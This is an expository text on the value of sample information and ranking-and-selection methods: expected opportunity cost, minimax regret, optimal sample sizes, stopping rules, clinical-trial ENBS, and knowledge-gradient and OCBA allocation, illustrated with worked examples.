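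Suppose the company can run a pilot that gives the right answer 80% of the time. A favourable result would lower the EOC of approving by $1.29 million, to about $0.71 million. An unfavourable result would raise it to about $3.64 million, but the company would still approve the campaign, because the campaign would still have a 27% chance of earning $40 million. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.56 and 0.44, the two EOCs average $2 million, the same as before the pilot. The pilot's EVSI is therefore zero, even though either result would change the EOC.

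A pilot that is right 95% of the time would have value because the company would drop the campaign after an unfavourable result. The average EOC would then be $1.3 million, with $0.1 million from campaigns wrongly approved and $1.2 million from campaigns wrongly dropped. The EVSI is the resulting reduction in EOC, $0.7 million.

One line of *The value of information* makes a related error by treating the option chosen after the sample as a single fixed option and evaluating it under the prior. No fixed option has a higher expected value than d₀ under the prior, so by that formula EVSI could never be positive. The worked examples in the same notes avoid the error by selecting an option separately for each sample result.

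### The probability of correct selection

Some choosers want to be right as often as possible, whatever their mistakes cost. They maximise the probability of correct selection. According to *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020), this corresponds to a 0-1 loss, under which only the best option earns a reward, while EOC corresponds to a loss that grows in proportion to the shortfall. The two aims can lead to different choices. If the prior for good demand in the launch example is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the figures are:

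| | Probability of being right | Expected payoff | EOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.4 | 20 | 60 |
| Do not launch | 0.6 | 0 | 80 |

Launching will probably turn out to be the wrong choice, but it has the lower EOC because a missed success costs twice as much as a failed launch. A firm that minimises EOC launches whenever the probability of good demand is above 1/3, while a firm that wants to be right as often as possible launches only when it is above 1/2.

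The aims can also disagree about what to sample. With an even prior, the firm could choose between the 0.8 market test and the earlier alternative whose only errors are favourable reports when demand is bad. The 0.8 test leads to the right decision 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the alternative. But it leaves an EOC of 30, compared with 25, because the alternative makes only the less costly kind of mistake. Herrmann and Mehta therefore give a separate sampling procedure for each aim.

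In *Expected Opportunity Cost Guarantees and Indifference Zone Selection Procedures*, Chick (2003) argues that expected opportunity cost (EOC) may make more sense in business. Being wrong 99% of the time at $1 a mistake has an EOC of $0.99, while being wrong 1% of the time at $1,000 a mistake has an EOC of $10.

When several options are nearly equal, the probability of correct selection can look alarmingly low. Wolff, Qendri and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Communicating the Impact of Parameter Uncertainty*, examined a model of 37 breast cancer prevention strategies, all but one of which used mammography screening. At some rates of exchange between money and health, the strategy with the highest expected net benefit had less than a 20% chance of being the best. With so many similar strategies, few could come first in many simulations, and a close second earned no credit. Yet the expected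 losses of the top two strategies differed by at most €250. Wolff and colleagues recommend showing policy makers both measures in one chart. By the first identity, the lowest expected loss in such a chart equals the EVPI.

The number of options is not the only reason for the difference. Statisticians often want a guarantee that holds whatever the true values are, and so average over possible samples in a fixed state, without a prior. Consider a choice between an option worth exactly 0 and another whose true mean is θ. The chooser takes the second option if its sample average is positive. If the sample average is normally distributed around θ with standard error s, the EOC in that state is

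|θ| × Φ(−|θ|/s),

where Φ(−|θ|/s) is the probability of picking the wrong option. As θ approaches zero this probability rises towards a half, but the mistake costs almost nothing. As θ moves away from zero, a mistake costs more but soon becomes very unlikely. Chick and colleagues calculate that the EOC peaks when |θ| is about 0.75 standard errors. The probability of a mistake there is about 23%, and the EOC is 0.17 standard errors.

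For this reason, a procedure can guarantee that EOC stays within a set limit whatever the true values are, as Chick's 2003 procedure does. The usual guarantee of correct selection requires the best option to be better than the others by some minimum amount, because no finite sample can reliably separate options that are almost equal.

Correct selection is a sensible aim when all mistakes cost the same. Suppose a mechanic has to find the one faulty part in a machine, and replacing any other part leaves it equally broken. The EOC is then the cost of a mistake times its probability, so minimising the probability of a mistake also minimises the EOC.

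### Squared opportunity cost

A chooser who especially dislikes large mistakes might minimise the expected squared opportunity cost. In the launch example, this makes a missed success count four times as much as a failed launch. If the prior probability of good demand is only 0.25, launching has an expected payoff of −25, so a risk-neutral firm would stay out. But the expected squared opportunity cost is 0.75 × 100² = 7,500 for launching and 0.25 × 200² = 10,000 for staying out, so a firm minimising that quantity would launch.

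The equivalence fails when opportunity cost is squared. If M is the best payoff in a state and f is the option's payoff in that state, then (M − f)² = M² − 2Mf + f². The middle term multiplies f by M, which varies from state to state, so M no longer drops out of the comparison as a constant.

Squaring opportunity costs therefore does not express risk aversion. Risk aversion gives extra weight to low payoffs, while squaring gives extra weight to large shortfalls from the best payoff, including missed profits. A risk-averse firm would refuse this launch even more firmly than a risk-neutral one, since launching loses 25 on average and not launching gives a sure 0.

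Economists have proposed unequal weights of this kind to describe how people choose. Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, credits regret theory to Bell and to Loomes and Sugden, who introduced it in 1982 and based preferences on expected regret. If regret were always proportional to the opportunity cost measured in utility, the theory would reduce to maximising expected utility, by the derivation above.

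### Worst-case regret and added options

A decision-maker with no prior cannot calculate an EOC. For this situation, Leonard Savage proposed a rule in 1951, now called minimax regret, which chooses the option whose largest possible opportunity cost is smallest. In the launch example, the largest opportunity cost is 100 for launching and 200 for staying out, so the firm launches. It would launch even if good demand were known to have a probability of only 0.01, although launching would then lose 97 on average.

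The option with the highest expected payoff also has the lowest expected opportunity cost, but the option with the best worst-case payoff need not have the lowest worst-case opportunity cost. The worst payoff is −100 for launching and 0 for staying out, so a firm choosing by worst-case payoff would stay out. Opportunity cost is the best payoff in a state minus the option's payoff in that state, and this subtraction can change which state is worst for an option.

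Bonanno treats regret as a feeling that depends on what the chooser later finds out. In one of Bonanno's examples, the minimax choice changes if the chooser will learn the payoff received but not the state. The opportunity costs used to calculate EVSI, however, count in full even if nobody ever discovers them.

Since opportunity cost compares an option with its rivals, one might expect a new rival to upset the ranking. Suppose the firm in the launch example, with an even prior, can instead sign a contract that pays 200 if demand is bad and costs 300 if demand is good:

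| | Launch | Do not launch | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payoff | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| EOC without the contract | 50 | 100 | |
| EOC with the contract | 150 | 200 | 250 |
| Worst opportunity cost without the contract | 100 | 200 | |
| Worst opportunity cost with the contract | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Expected squared cost without the contract | 5,000 | 20,000 | |
| Expected squared cost with the contract | 45,000 | 40,000 | 125,000 |

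The contract raises the expected payoff of always choosing the best option from 100 to 200, which adds 100 to the EOC of both original options. Launching therefore still beats staying out by 50. But under worst-case regret or squared cost, adding the contract makes staying out the best option, even though the firm would not sign the contract under either rule. *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a university problem set, includes an exercise on this kind of reversal. Such reversals violate Chernoff's condition, which says that an option acceptable in a set must remain acceptable in any subset that includes it.

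Gulko and Leung (2015), in *Maximin Safety*, explain that the ranking of two options by expected utility never depends on what other options are available, but the ranking by worst-case regret can. EOC is as stable as expected utility because, for a given set of options, it equals a constant minus the expected payoff. Gulko and Leung also point out that adding an option that is worse than another in every state leaves all existing regrets unchanged. For example, someone choosing between one $10 lottery ticket and two $5 tickets can ignore the option of burning the money.

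The contract does not change the ranking, but it makes the market test more valuable. After an unfavourable report, the contract's expected payoff is 0.2 × (−300) + 0.8 × 200 = 100, so the firm would now sign it instead of staying out. The EVSI rises from 20 to 70, and the average EOC after the test is 150 − 70 = 80.

Worst-case regret can also be used to value data. In *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026) consider a public body that has one estimate of a policy's effect and no prior. It can adopt the policy, reject it or pay for another study. For each possible true effect, they add the expected opportunity cost of a wrong decision to the expected cost of further research, and look for the decision rule that minimises the largest total. Their A-value is the highest price at which the body would still pay for the study under this rule, and is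 a counterpart to EVSI for decision-makers without a prior.

They applied it to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout and a follow-up study as precise as the original. The median A-value was about $3,500 and the mean $310,000, so a few programmes accounted for most of the value. If each follow-up cost $500,000, further research was worthwhile under the rule for only three programmes.

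Epanomeritakis and Viviano also compared their ranking with one from a prior fitted to all the programmes together. The two rankings differed most for programmes with imprecise estimates. With the fitted prior, another imprecise study was unlikely to change the decision and so had little value, whereas without a prior the same imprecision made a large mistake possible, and the A-value was high. Under the worst-case approach, the public body does not have to defend a prior, but it may spend money guarding against very unlikely effects.

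## How many samples are worth taking

EVSI never falls as the number of samples increases, but it cannot exceed EVPI, while the total cost of sampling grows without limit. A decision maker who pays for samples therefore has a best number to take, which may be zero. This number is easiest to find when one option has unknown value, the alternative is known to be worth exactly 0, and the data follow a normal distribution. For example, a firm might test a new factory layout by computer simulation, where the payoff is the gain over the present layout and each run is one sample.

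### How far the posterior mean can move

Let θ be the true mean payoff of the unknown option. Each sample is normally distributed with mean θ and known standard deviation σ. The prior for θ is also normal, with mean m and variance σ²/n₀. As in the shortcut of Li and colleagues, n₀ is the number of samples that would carry as much information as the prior.

After n samples with average x̄, Bayes' rule gives the posterior mean

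M = (n₀m + n·x̄) / (n₀ + n).

A risk-neutral chooser takes the unknown option if M is above 0 and the alternative if it is below. To value the samples in advance, the chooser needs to know only how M is likely to vary. Its expected value is m, because posteriors average to the prior. Its spread comes from two sources of uncertainty about x̄, namely θ itself, with variance σ²/n₀, and the sampling error, with variance σ²/n. M moves only n/(n₀ + n) times as far as x̄ does, so its variance is the sum of these two variances multiplied by the square of that fraction:

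s² = σ²n / (n₀(n₀ + n)).

*The Conjunction of the Knowledge Gradient and the Economic Approach to Simulation* (Chick and Frazier, 2009) takes this result from Morris DeGroot's 1970 textbook on statistical decisions. The standard deviation s is 0 when n is 0, since the estimate cannot move without data, and it approaches the prior standard deviation σ/√n₀ as n grows. Its square, s², equals the prior variance minus the posterior variance, so samples that will remove more uncertainty are expected to move the estimate further.

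### The formula for EVSI

Suppose m is below 0, so that the chooser would reject the option today. Sampling changes the choice only if M comes out above 0, and the expected gain is then M. Averaging that gain over the part of the normal curve above 0 gives

EVSI(n) = s·Ψ(|m|/s), where Ψ(z) = φ(z) − zΦ(−z).

φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(−z) is the area under the curve to the left of −z. The formula is the same by symmetry if m is above 0, but the gain then comes from avoiding a bad option instead of finding a good one.

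The ratio |m|/s is the number of standard deviations that M has to move before the choice changes. Ψ falls quickly as this ratio grows, from 0.399 at 0 to 0.083 at 1, 0.0085 at 2 and 0.0004 at 3. In inventory theory, Ψ is the newsvendor loss function, which gives the expected unmet demand of a seller who stocks z standard deviations more than average demand.

Putting the prior standard deviation σ/√n₀ in place of s gives the EVPI.

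### The best fixed number

Chick and colleagues work through an example with σ = 100,000, m = 0, n₀ = 5 and a cost of 1 per sample. The EVPI is 44,721 × 0.399, or about 17,841. Since the EOC that remains after sampling is EVPI minus EVSI, the total cost of a plan is the sampling bill plus that remainder:

| Samples | EVSI | Remaining EOC | Sampling cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17,841 | 0 | 17,841 |
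| 1 | 7,284 | 10,558 | 1 | 10,559 |
| 20 | 15,958 | 1,884 | 20 | 1,904 |
| 100 | 17,411 | 430 | 100 | 530 |
| 207 | 17,630 | 212 | 207 | 419 |
| 500 | 17,753 | 89 | 500 | 589 |
| 1,000 | 17,797 | 44 | 1,000 | 1,044 |

The first sample is worth two fifths of the EVPI. Total cost is lowest with 207 samples, at 418.6. It rises only to 440 with 150 samples and to 447 with 300, so moderate errors in choosing the number do little harm.

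A short calculation shows where 207 comes from. When m is 0, EVSI is the EVPI times √(n/(n₀ + n)), and for large n the remaining EOC is close to EVPI × n₀ / (2(n₀ + n)). If each sample costs c, adding the bill cn and minimising the total gives

n₀ + n ≈ √(EVPI × n₀ / 2c).

In the example, the best total is about 211, made up of 206 samples and the 5 in the prior. The total sampling cost and the remaining EOC are then nearly equal (see the table). Because of the square root, the best total changes less than proportionally with the price per sample. If each sample cost 1/8 instead of 1, the chooser should take 594 samples, less than three times as many, and the sampling cost and EOC would be about 74 and 75.

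### Fixed budgets and fixed error rates

According to Chick and colleagues, most of the literature on choosing the best of several options by sampling starts from either a budget or an error rate. A fixed-budget procedure tries to make the best choice with a given number of samples. A fixed-precision procedure tries to take as few samples as possible while keeping the probability of a mistake below a set level. The calculation above used neither a budget nor an error rate. Chick and colleagues call the approach that adds the two costs together the "economics of selection".

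The difference is large in the example. If the true mean is 2,000, a chooser who takes 207 samples will wrongly reject the option about 39% of the time, far above the usual 5% standard. Each wrong rejection loses only 2,000, so the expected loss is about 774. Reducing the error rate to 5% would take about 6,760 samples, which would cost far more than the loss they prevent. Under the prior, taking that many would be economical only if each sample cost less than about a thousandth of a unit. For true means above about 11,400, mistakes lose more, but 207 samples already keep the error rate below 5%.

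Chick and colleagues also compared the approaches by simulation, with five options and costs per sample from 1/16 to 64. The fixed-precision methods took the same number of samples whatever the price, so their sampling costs rose in proportion to it. The fixed-budget methods always spent 3,200, even when the last samples weren't worth buying. The economic methods took fewer samples as the price rose, and made more mistakes as a result. No method had the lowest total cost in every case, and a fixed budget could do well if it happened to suit the problem. But the chooser has to guess such a budget, whereas the economic methods calculate one.

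To decide how many samples are worth taking, the chooser has to measure the burden of sampling and the harm from mistakes in the same unit. A firm would naturally use money. For a clinical trial, Chick and colleagues suggest that one could instead count patients, weighing those who receive the worse treatment during the trial against those who would receive it afterwards if the trial led to the wrong choice.

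### Stopping as results arrive

A chooser who can see each result before paying for the next sample can do better than with any fixed number of samples. If the true mean is 60,000, the first twenty samples will usually make the choice clear, and the other 187 are nearly wasted. If the true mean is close to 0, it may be worth taking more than 207.

After each sample, the chooser compares the value of stopping with the value of taking one more sample and then continuing optimally. The second value is hard to calculate because it depends on what the chooser would do after every later sample. In 1961, the statistician Herman Chernoff addressed this difficulty by treating the running total of the data as a continuous random motion. The best stopping rule then follows from an equation for heat flow in a region whose boundary is unknown.

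Chick and Frazier solve this equation numerically for the case of a constant cost per sample. By rescaling the problem, they need only one solution for all values of c and σ. After t samples, the chooser should continue as long as

|M| < c^(1/3) σ^(2/3) · b( σ^(2/3) / (c^(2/3)(n₀ + t)) ),

where b is a fixed increasing function that they computed once. The right-hand side is the stopping boundary. It is wide at first, so only a very high or very low estimate justifies stopping early, and it narrows as data accumulate.

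In the example, Chick and colleagues simulated this rule 10,000 times. It took 119 samples on average, and the total cost was 189. Solving the equation numerically gives the same number of samples and a total cost of 195. Both totals are less than half of the 418.6 for the best fixed number. The rule takes fewer samples and makes better choices, with an EOC of about 70, calculated from the simulated figures, compared with 212 for the best fixed number. Its drawback is that the chooser cannot plan on a particular number of samples, since the standard deviation of that number was 164, larger than the average.

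The probability of a mistake at the moment of stopping is lowest for runs that stop early and rises with the number of samples taken. Early on, the posterior is still wide and a wrong choice could lose a lot, so stopping requires strong evidence. After many samples with the estimate still near 0, the two options are probably almost equal, and the chooser can stop without knowing which is better.

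Sampling must also end at some point, whatever the results. When M is exactly 0 and the prior and data together carry as much information as N samples, one more sample is worth about 39,900/N. Once N passes 39,900, no later sample can be worth its cost of 1.

### Guarding against the worst true mean

The figures so far average over a prior. Chick and colleagues also give a version for choosers who do not want to use one. The chooser takes n samples and follows the sign of their average. No single n gives the lowest total cost for every true mean θ. If θ is 0 every sample is wasted, while for other values sampling pays. Chick and colleagues therefore choose the n whose highest cost over all values of θ is as low as possible. As the earlier formula for EOC in a fixed state showed, the worst θ is about 0.75 standard errors from 0, which leaves an EOC of 0.17σ/√n. The highest total cost is then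 cn + 0.17σ/√n, and the n that minimises it is

n* = (0.17σ / 2c)^(2/3).

This gives about 416 samples in the example, twice the 207 chosen using the prior. With 416 samples, the total cost is highest when the true mean is about 3,700 in either direction, where it reaches about 1,249. With 207 samples, the highest total cost would be about 1,388. Averaged over the prior, however, the total cost is 522 with 416 samples and 419 with 207. Taking the larger sample therefore raises the average cost by about 100 and lowers the worst-case cost by about 140.

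Means as small as 3,700 are fairly unlikely under the prior, which has a standard deviation of about 44,700, so using it leads to fewer samples. Someone who trusts the prior has little reason to take the extra 209 samples, but someone who made it up for convenience might have reason to.

Both versions assume that the chooser knows σ. Without a limit on σ, the highest total cost in the methods that Chick and colleagues study is infinite, because noisier data require ever more samples. The chooser can either set an upper limit on σ or estimate it from a first batch of samples. In their simulations, estimating σ from ten samples of each option gave total costs very close to those with σ known.

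### When a few samples are worth almost nothing

With m = 0, the slightest evidence can tip the choice, and the first sample is the most valuable. The pattern changes when the prior clearly favours one side. Keep the other numbers in the example but let m be −100,000, so that the unknown option looks bad by more than two prior standard deviations. The EVPI falls from 17,841 to 197, and the value of sampling develops as follows:

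| Samples | EVSI | EVSI minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00007 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.07 | −1.9 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 34 | 24 |
| 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 50 | 137 | 87 |
| 100 | 164 | 64 |

One sample is worth almost nothing because it is very unlikely to move the estimate, M, past 0. The standard deviation of M after one sample is about 18,300, so M would have to rise by 5.5 standard deviations to cross 0. After 20 samples, it would have to rise by only 2.5. Each additional sample adds more value than the one before until about the ninth, after which each adds less.

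The formula shows that this happens whenever m differs from 0. A small increase in s raises EVSI by φ(|m|/s) times that increase. As s approaches 0, |m|/s grows without limit and φ shrinks towards 0 much faster than s does, so the curve of EVSI against n starts out flat. If m is close to 0, the flat part is shorter than a single sample, so the chooser never notices it.

Flight, Brennan and colleagues (2025), in *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials*, give the usual rule for the size of a trial, which is to recruit patients until the expected benefit of one more equals its cost. With increasing returns, the two can be equal at two sample sizes. Here they are equal near the third sample, where sampling is least profitable, and again near the fiftieth, where it is most profitable. The chooser therefore has to compare whole plans, including not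 sampling at all.

Increasing returns also make demand for samples change abruptly with price. In this example, the chooser should buy about 18 samples at a price of 4 each but none at 4.10, because no number of samples is worth that much per sample on average.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described this pattern in 1984. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (Chade and Schlee, 2002) extends their finding beyond problems with finitely many states and possible results. In some problems, diminishing returns never set in. In the launch example, the value of the market test rose in a straight line once its reliability passed 2/3. *On the Economic Value of Signals* (Bagh and Kusunose, 2019) gives conditions under which a signal's value curves upwards over the whole range of the input that produces it.

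Radner and Stiglitz noted that their result depends on how the quantity of information is measured. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by the expected distance of the posterior from the prior, and lets the chooser pick the most useful information of any given quantity. The marginal value of information then never increases, and the first small amount has positive value, because the chooser can replace a weak study with a small chance of a strong one. In the table, five samples cost 5 and are worth 6.7, while a one-in-ten chance of buying fifty costs the same on average but is worth 13.7.

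This does not make the first few samples in the table more valuable. Someone who can buy only ordinary samples still faces increasing returns. If Whitmeyer instead assumes that the chooser gets the least useful information of each quantity, a small amount is worthless for almost every prior.

Increasing returns are a particular problem for simple stopping rules. Since the best rule is hard to calculate, one shortcut is to continue sampling only if the next sample alone is worth its cost. Chick and Frazier tested this with σ = 100,000, a cost of 1 per sample, a prior mean of 0 and a prior worth 100 samples. The shortcut stopped after 10.5 samples on average and yielded 1,474 net of sampling costs, while the best rule took 322 samples and yielded 3,405. Taking the best fixed number of samples would have yielded 3,170. The shortcut fails because a few early results can push the estimate away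 from 0. No single sample is then likely to bring it back, although a larger batch might.

They fix this by asking whether a batch of further samples, of any size, would be worth its cost. If so, the chooser takes one sample and asks again. This rule earned 3,219, about 5% less than the best rule, and it needs only the EVSI formula. When several options are unknown, increasing returns also affect how to divide samples among them. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) finds that it is often better to ignore some options completely.

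### Clinical trials and the number of patients affected

One choice between treatments can apply to thousands of patients, and all of them benefit if a trial improves it. Health economists therefore calculate EVSI per patient and multiply it by the number of patients whose treatment depends on the decision. Subtracting the cost of the trial gives the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS):

ENBS = (EVSI per patient × patients affected) − cost of the trial.

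Jackson and colleagues say the usual practice is to choose the sample size that maximises the expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS). A trial is worth running if its ENBS is above 0.

*Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* applies this to the online weight-maintenance programme, which is meant for people who have completed a weight-loss course. The 24 trial designs differ in size (500 or 2,000 participants), length of follow-up (one or two years) and which courses the participants have completed. Four experts supplied the prior for the programme's effect on weight. The analysis counts patients in England over ten years and gives less weight to later years. Three of the two-year trials with 2,000 participants compare as follows:

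| Patients who have completed | Patients per year | EVSI per patient | Total EVSI | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the five courses | 89,742 | £20.47 | £15.8 million | £13.2 million |
| A diabetes prevention course | 53,000 | £29.39 | £13.4 million | £10.8 million |
| A diabetes remission course | 960 | £20.15 | £0.2 million | −£2.4 million |

Each trial would cost about £2.6 million. The first and last are worth almost the same per patient, but only the first is worth running, because its result would affect nearly a hundred times as many people. Of the 24 designs, 12 have a positive expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS), and the first trial has the highest.

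The best size for a trial also depends on how many patients its results would affect. Going from 500 to 2,000 participants with two years of follow-up adds about £570,000 to the cost. The larger trial raises the total EVSI by about £2.4 million for patients from all five courses. For the 18,323 a year who complete a behavioural weight-management course, the increase is about £557,000, so the smaller trial is slightly better for that group.

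Multiplying by all patients over ten years ignores the time a trial takes. If nobody can benefit from the result until the two years of follow-up are over, the ENBS of the best design falls from £13.2 million to about £9.6 million. Its advantage over the same trial with one year of follow-up falls from £2.7 million to about £0.5 million.

What patients receive while the trial runs matters even more. The programme already looks worthwhile, with an expected net benefit of about £295 per patient. The EVSI measures the improvement over adopting it now. Withholding it from about 90,000 people a year for two years would forgo about £52 million, several times what the trial is worth. The ENBS of £13.2 million therefore holds only if the health service offers the programme during the trial, or would not have adopted it without one.

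In *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information*, Dymock, Marsh and colleagues (2026) build this into their version of ENBS by valuing the treatments the population receives during the trial separately from those it receives afterwards.

Investigators can also decide whether to stop a trial as results arrive, although outcomes may take months or years to appear. Flight and colleagues describe a stopping boundary that allows for this delay. When the estimate crosses the boundary, investigators stop recruiting but follow up the patients already treated before choosing a treatment. The method is useful only if follow-up is shorter than recruitment, since otherwise all the patients are enrolled before the first results come in. The prior mean also determines whether to run a trial and which kind. If it is far from 0, it is best to choose a treatment without a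 trial. Closer to 0, a trial of fixed size is best, and closer still, a trial that can stop early is best.

Flight and colleagues replayed three British trials by drawing repeatedly from their data. The sizes are in pairs of patients, with one patient on each treatment:

| Trial | Original size | Best fixed size | Average size with early stopping | Gain in net benefit from early stopping over original |
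|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery or a sling for a broken upper arm | 125 | 112 | 73 | 0.27% |
| Computer-based speech therapy after a stroke | 95 | 435 | 166 | 6.7% |
| Hydroxychloroquine for arthritis of the hand | 124 | 177 | 174 | 0.19% |

By the economic calculation, one trial should have been smaller and the other two larger. Only the speech therapy trial was far from the best size, and the gain there was nearly £7 million. The gains in the other two are tiny percentages of a net benefit of more than £50 million, which fits the earlier finding that total cost changes little near the best sample size. In the fracture trial, stopping early would still have cut the cost of the research by about 15%, from £1.47 million to £1.25 million.

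The stopping boundary assumes normally distributed data and a fairly simple model of costs and benefits. Dymock and colleagues avoid these assumptions by recalculating ENBS at each interim analysis, a planned look at the data during the trial. If the next batch of patients is worth its cost, the trial continues. This rule accounts only for the next batch, so it can understate the value of continuing. They therefore also calculate what the next batch would be worth if it removed all uncertainty. If even that value is below the batch's cost, the trial should stop.

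Between these two limits, the analyst has to look further ahead, and each additional batch multiplies the computation. With 1,000 simulated data sets per batch, looking three batches ahead means evaluating a billion possible sequences of results.

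## Which option to sample next

When a firm has several untested factory layouts instead of one, it must decide which layout to simulate in each run as well as how many runs to buy. Suppose the number of runs is fixed, each run costs the same, and the firm will adopt the layout with the highest posterior mean at the end. The total cost of sampling is then the same whichever layouts the firm simulates, so a risk-neutral firm wants the plan with the highest EVSI, which is also the plan with the lowest EOC.

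As with stopping rules, the best plan is usually too hard to calculate, because the value of each sample depends on the later ones. Herrmann and Mehta study problems with 36 quantities to measure and 15 possible readings of each. There are 540 possibilities for the first sample and 291,600 for the first two, and the chooser has 180 samples to allocate. Practical procedures therefore solve a simpler problem.

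### The knowledge gradient

One simplification is to treat every sample as if it were the last. The chooser calculates the EVSI of a single observation of each option, samples the option with the highest EVSI, updates the posterior and repeats the process. Researchers call this one-step EVSI the knowledge gradient.

For normally distributed data it needs only the formula for EVSI from the previous section. Let s be the standard deviation of the shift that one more sample would cause in an option's posterior mean. Let g be the gap between that mean and the highest mean among the other options. Then

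one-step EVSI = s·Ψ(g/s),

where Ψ is the newsvendor loss function. For the current leader, g is its lead over the runner-up, since the choice changes only if the leader falls that far. For any other option, g is the distance it has to climb to overtake the leader.

Take three options with posterior means of 10, 9 and 6, and typical shifts (values of s) of 0.5, 1 and 3:

| Option | Posterior mean | Typical shift | Gap | Chance that one sample changes the choice | One-step EVSI |
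|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 2% | 0.004 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.083 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 4 | 9% | 0.127 |

The next sample goes to C, although C has the lowest mean and a sample of B is more likely to change the choice. If C overtakes A, it does so by about 1.4 on average, compared with about 0.5 for B, and this larger gain more than makes up for the lower probability.

The shifts differ because the chooser knows more about some options than others. If an option's prior and data together carry as much information as n samples, its typical shift is σ/√(n(n + 1)). With σ at 4.24 for all three options, the shifts in the table correspond to about eight samples' worth of information on A, four on B and one on C. A second sample of C would have a typical shift of 1.7, compared with 3 for the first. If the first sample leaves C's mean at 6, C's one-step EVSI falls from 0.127 to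 0.006, so the next sample goes to B.

The rule is optimal by definition when only one sample remains. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) states that it is also certain to find the best option as the number of samples grows without limit. With normal beliefs, this is because Ψ is never exactly zero, so sampling a neglected option eventually becomes worth more than sampling one the chooser has already sampled many times. Neither property guarantees much about how well the rule performs with 50 or 200 samples, which is the budget most choosers have.

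The rule also applies when sampling one option gives information about others, as when testing one dose of a drug gives information about neighbouring doses. The chooser then has to work out how the sample would change the estimated means of all the options together. Peter Frazier, Warren Powell and Savas Dayanik published this version in 2009.

### Minimising a bound on the loss

A chooser who samples in larger batches must decide how to divide each batch among the options. Chick and Inoue (2001), in *New Two-Stage and Sequential Procedures for Selecting the Best Simulated System*, base this decision on the EOC that will remain after the batch. With more than two options, that EOC has no convenient formula, because any of the leader's rivals might be the true best. They instead use a bound that is easy to calculate, the sum of the EOCs from comparing the leader with each rival separately.

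In the example, comparing A with B adds 0.63 to the bound and comparing A with C adds 0.46, for a total of 1.09. The true EOC is lower because, when B and C are both better than A, the chooser loses only the larger of the two shortfalls, but the bound includes both.

The next step is to find the division of the batch that makes the bound as small as possible. Chick and Inoue solve this approximately, by treating the batch as very large. Branke, Chick and Schmidt (2007), in *Selecting a Selection Procedure*, set out the resulting allocation for standard deviations that the chooser has to estimate. When the standard deviations are known it becomes simpler, and each option's total number of samples, including earlier ones, should be proportional to

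σ·√w,

where σ is the standard deviation of one sample of that option and w is a weight. A rival's weight measures how fast its term in the bound falls as the comparison with the leader becomes more precise. The leader's weight is the sum of the rivals' weights, since the leader takes part in every comparison.

The weights depend on what the chooser wants to minimise. Let d be the standard deviation of the posterior difference between the leader and a rival, g the gap between their means, and z = g/d. The weight is φ(z)/d in the opportunity-cost version of the procedure and zφ(z)/d² in the correct-selection version. If two rivals are equally likely to be better than the leader, but one trails it by much less, the correct-selection version puts relatively more samples on the close one than the opportunity-cost version does. Those samples make a mistake less likely, but the expected loss from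 that mistake is small.

In the example, the opportunity-cost version splits ten samples into about two for A, four for B and four for C. A gets the fewest, despite having the largest weight, because it already has eight samples' worth of information. C gets no more than B, even though the knowledge gradient ranks C first, because much of the benefit of sampling C comes from the first few samples.

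Chick and Inoue also allow samples of different options to have different costs and different amounts of noise. To handle these differences, they accept an approximate solution, which minimises a bound and assumes a large batch.

### Optimal computing budget allocation

Optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA) is a separate line of work that Chun-Hung Chen began in the mid-1990s. Its original aim was to maximise the probability of correct selection for a given amount of computing. Like the procedures of Chick and Inoue, it uses posterior distributions and approximates the probability or loss by comparing the leader with each rival, but it predicts the effect of more samples differently.

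He, Chick and Chen, in *The Opportunity Cost and OCBA Selection Procedures in Ordinal Optimization*, test a version that fixes the ratios between the numbers of samples. For two rivals i and j,

n_i / n_j = (σ_i/g_i)² / (σ_j/g_j)².

A rival gets more samples if its data are noisy and fewer if it is far behind. The leader gets its own σ times the square root of the sum of (n_i/σ_i)² over its rivals. In the three-option example, where the noise is equal and the gaps are 1 and 4, B should have 16 samples for every one of C's, and A about 16. The next sample would therefore go to B rather than C.

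The ratios assume that the current means are correct, even though C's mean of 6 rests on about one sample's worth of information. In practice, the chooser first samples every option several times, so that no mean is as poorly known as C's. For example, He and colleagues start with at least ten samples of each option.

They also introduce a version for opportunity cost, which works one step at a time. It assumes that a few more samples of an option would leave its mean unchanged and reduce its variance. For each option, it calculates how much this would lower the same kind of bound that Chick and Inoue use, then samples the option with the largest reduction. One more sample would lower the bound by 0.03 if taken from A, 0.07 from B and 0.27 from C, so this version samples C, as the knowledge gradient does.

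The two calculations still differ. Under the knowledge gradient, a sample has value only because it may move the mean far enough to change the choice. The OCBA calculation holds the mean fixed, so the leader cannot change and the 0.27 is not an EVSI. It is a quick indication of where uncertainty about the leader adds most to the expected opportunity cost.

### Tests of the procedures

Since all these procedures rely on approximations, researchers have mostly compared them by simulation. He and colleagues counted the samples that six procedures needed to reach a given EOC. Four of their test problems have ten options each:

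| Procedure | Evenly spaced means, equal noise | Better options less noisy | Better options noisier | All rivals tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 3,420 | over 5,000 | over 50,000 | 4,450 |
| In proportion to variance | 2,500 | 4,310 | 41,520 | 3,680 |
| Chick and Inoue, correct selection | 1,180 | 4,210 | over 50,000 | 3,710 |
| Chick and Inoue, opportunity cost | 910 | 1,900 | 38,330 | 2,970 |
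| OCBA, correct selection | 990 | 2,300 | 38,310 | 2,890 |
| OCBA, opportunity cost | 930 | 1,920 | 36,840 | 3,010 |

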